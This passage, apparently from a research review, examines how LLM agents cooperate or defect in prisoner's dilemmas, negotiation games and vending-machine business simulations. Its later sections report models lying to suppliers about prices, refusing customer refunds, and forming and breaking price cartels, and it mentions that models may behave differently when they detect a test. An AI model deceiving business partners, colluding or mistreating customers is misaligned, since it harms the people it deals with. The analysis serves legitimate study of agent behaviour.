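The explicit policy helped GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 most, while o3 responded best to the bonus. Hiding information more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, but the model still completed only about an eighth of the possible tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with less information, though its results varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

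According to the paper, the explicit policy helps models that can't do the task, and the bonus helps those that won't share. The results fit this only loosely. GPT-5-mini doubled its output with the explicit policy, but it could already request information and submit tasks, since it completed 95% of the possible tasks when the program answered its requests. The policy also told agents to send information to whoever asked for it, and that instruction may explain the gain. With the bonus, o3 answered somewhat more requests, but it also submitted 77% of its finished tasks, up from 45%, although the bonus paid nothing for submitting.

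### Five questions to ask in order

In a real social dilemma, a model may defect and lose points because it is short-sighted or for any of the reasons seen in this company. Asking five questions in order narrows down the cause.

1. Does the model know the rules? A researcher can quiz it on the payoffs, the effect of each move and the record so far, as Fontana and colleagues did. Wrong answers mean that the defection may be a misunderstanding. Correct answers rule that out.
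2. Can it compute the totals? If it correctly finds that steady cooperation with grim trigger earns more at δ = 0.8 and defects anyway, poor arithmetic isn't the cause, just as it wasn't when Llama 3 70B overfished.
3. Does it predict the partner correctly? The model has to say how the partner would respond to cooperation and to defection, not just what it will do next. If it wrongly expects the partner to defect whatever it does, defecting follows sensibly from a false belief. If its forecast is right, the belief isn't to blame.
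4. Does its play change with δ? At δ = 0.3, defecting against grim trigger earns 5.4 points on average and cooperating earns 4.3, so the better choice is the reverse of the one at 0.8. A model that switches between the two is taking the future into account. If it defects at both values, short-sightedness remains a possible explanation.
5. Does it defect when defection is optimal? The coin-flip control suggested for the reminder would answer this. A model that cooperates even with the coin-flipper may be acting from habit or preference, but one that defects there and cooperates with grim trigger at 0.8 isn't cooperating out of habit.

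The order matters because an early failure makes the later answers hard to interpret. For example, a model may ignore δ only because it misread the payoffs.

Suppose a model answers the first three questions correctly and still defects against grim trigger at 0.8. It may give later rounds too little weight, or it may have another goal, such as outscoring its partner. To tell these apart, a researcher could use a game in which cooperating immediately earns the player 1 extra point and the partner 3. A short-sighted player would cooperate for the extra point, while a player with the goal of outscoring its partner would defect.

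Most of the experiments so far answer only one or two of these questions. Pal and colleagues measured each model's complete strategy and varied δ, but they didn't ask Claude Sonnet 4 to predict what its partner would do or what each plan would earn. Its constant defection when told to maximise its points therefore has several possible explanations. Tests of which prompt changes help are also hard to interpret, because one change can have several effects. A reminder that every round counts is also a hint about the right move, and an invented record of cooperation changes what the model predicts its partner will do.

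### The case against more prisoner's dilemmas

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli doubts that more experiments of this kind will reveal much about advanced agents. She argues that the games are so simple that their results may not carry over to real situations, but that in more complicated games it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. She adds that models respond strongly to wording unrelated to the incentives, have probably been trained on text about the classic games, and may detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

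Her remaining objection is that current models don't pursue goals consistently enough for "cooperation" and "defection" to mean much. A model might cooperate only because it is bad at strategy, and researchers might then wrongly conclude that it is safe.

Plenty of evidence supports the objection about wording. Claude Sonnet 4 switched to defection after one added sentence, and some models coped with trash but not with fish. GPT-4o mini cooperated in matches that would probably end after one round, so its cooperation there didn't come from good strategy. But the claim that models pursue goals weakly, for which Tilli cites research from 2024, is becoming less true. In the business simulations described below, recent models turned $500 into more than $10,000 over a simulated year.

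Tilli proposes measuring single properties of agents instead. Researchers would study how much a property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately how strongly a given agent has it. The properties she lists include how well an agent models others, whether it keeps commitments, whether it prefers to end up better off than others, and how much less it values later rewards than earlier ones (time discounting). A researcher can test one property with many different tasks, so the result depends less on any one scenario. It may also be easier to keep such tasks from looking like tests.

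Time discounting is the property closest to short-sighted defection. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measures it in the usual way, by having a model choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. No other player is involved, so the choice doesn't depend on trust.

A researcher could use the same method to reproduce the incentives of the prisoner's dilemma without a partner. The model would choose between two payment plans, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. One pays 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, and the other pays 3 in every round. These are the payoffs from defecting against grim trigger and from cooperating with it. If a model takes the steady 3 points here but defects in the game, impatience doesn't explain the defection, and the researcher should examine the model's predictions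 about its partner.

A model may not have a stable discount rate. A model that chooses consistently should be less willing to wait when the delay is longer and more willing when the later reward is larger. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers, including several reasoning models, didn't show this pattern. A discount rate estimated for such a model would predict little about how it plays.

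Even a reliable measure of how much a model values future rounds is useful only if it predicts how the model plays. Suppose a model values each round at 90% of the one before, and the game has a continuation probability of 0.8. The next round then counts for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 as much as the current one. That is above the 0.5 threshold for cooperating with a grim-trigger partner, so the model should cooperate. If it valued each round at only half of the one before, the figure would be 0.4 and it should defect. Researchers have to run the game to find out whether the model behaves as predicted. Tilli accepts this point. She notes that researchers could leave out or misdefine an important property, and she would keep simulated scenarios to test predictions made from the measured properties.

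### Negotiation over many turns

Negotiation is closer to what companies want agents to do. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model negotiate with each other in three games, with reasoning switched on and off where possible. In Deal or No Deal, two players discuss how to divide items that they value differently, then each submits a secret proposal. If together they claim more items than there are, both get nothing. In Clean Up, they rearrange objects on two grids until the grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, they agree on which items to keep aboard a sinking balloon.

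GPT-5 averaged 95.2 out of 100 across the English versions with reasoning on and 62.5 with it off. Reasoning raised its score in Deal or No Deal from 32.3 to 87.9. Reasoning didn't help every model family. Llama 3.3 70B scored 43.5 in the same game, while a version of it trained to reason scored 24.3.

These scores are weak evidence about short-sighted defection. They combine how often players finished a game without breaking its rules with how good the outcome was, mostly for the pair. More importantly, each negotiation has many turns but only one payoff, and nobody can return a concession in a later deal. In Deal or No Deal, a player who agrees to divide all the items and then secretly claims an extra one usually gets nothing immediately, because the two players' claims no longer match. So the player isn't giving up later gains for a better result now. The ten-round dividing games that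 Piche and colleagues used in training come closer to testing this, because a greedy claim can bring an immediate gain and the same partner can respond in the next round.

### Running a business for a year

Simulated businesses have a long future, unlike single negotiations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model's goal is clear because the prompt gives the bank balance at the end of the year as the only measure of success. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can compete, trade or work together, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

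A low balance can come from many kinds of mistake. In the shortest run of the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed without any partner tempting it to defect. It thought its orders had arrived before they had. When it couldn't stock the machine, it declared the business closed, then sent emails complaining about the fees it was still paying.

Newer models make far more money, sometimes dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier it was paying $1.00 for sodas when it was paying $1.35. The supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. Like the first of the five questions, this rule separates mistakes from deliberate choices.

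It is unclear whether these lies cost the models money later. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and averaged $14,428 over the year, and Opus 5.5 also lied and averaged $9,235. GPT-6 Astra never lied and averaged more than either, at $15,515. But these models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what the lies earned or cost.

Refusing refunds may even be the most profitable choice in the simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price among the factors that affect sales, but not how the business treats its customers. If refusing a refund never reduces later sales, a model maximizing only its balance gains nothing by paying one.

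Price-fixing between the machines is the closest thing to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each seller can gain by undercutting the others, but all of them earn less in a price war. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic reports that it also broke 11 truces, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

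The number of truces a model breaks doesn't show whether breaking them was short-sighted. Suppose a seller earns an extra $30 on the day it cuts its price, then loses $5 a day in the price war that follows. Breaking the truce pays only if fewer than six days of the year remain after that day. Andon Labs reports the models' balances and misconduct, but not what a model would have earned by keeping the truce.

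*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending benchmark, argues more generally that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Some newer business simulations therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions. For a broken truce, researchers could save the simulation just before the price cut and continue it many times from there. The model would cut its price in half of the runs and keep the truce in the rest, and the difference in average year-end balance would show how much money the decision cost or earned. Simulating a full year costs about $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, so the test is affordable. However, balances vary by thousands of dollars between runs, so detecting a small loss would take many repetitions.
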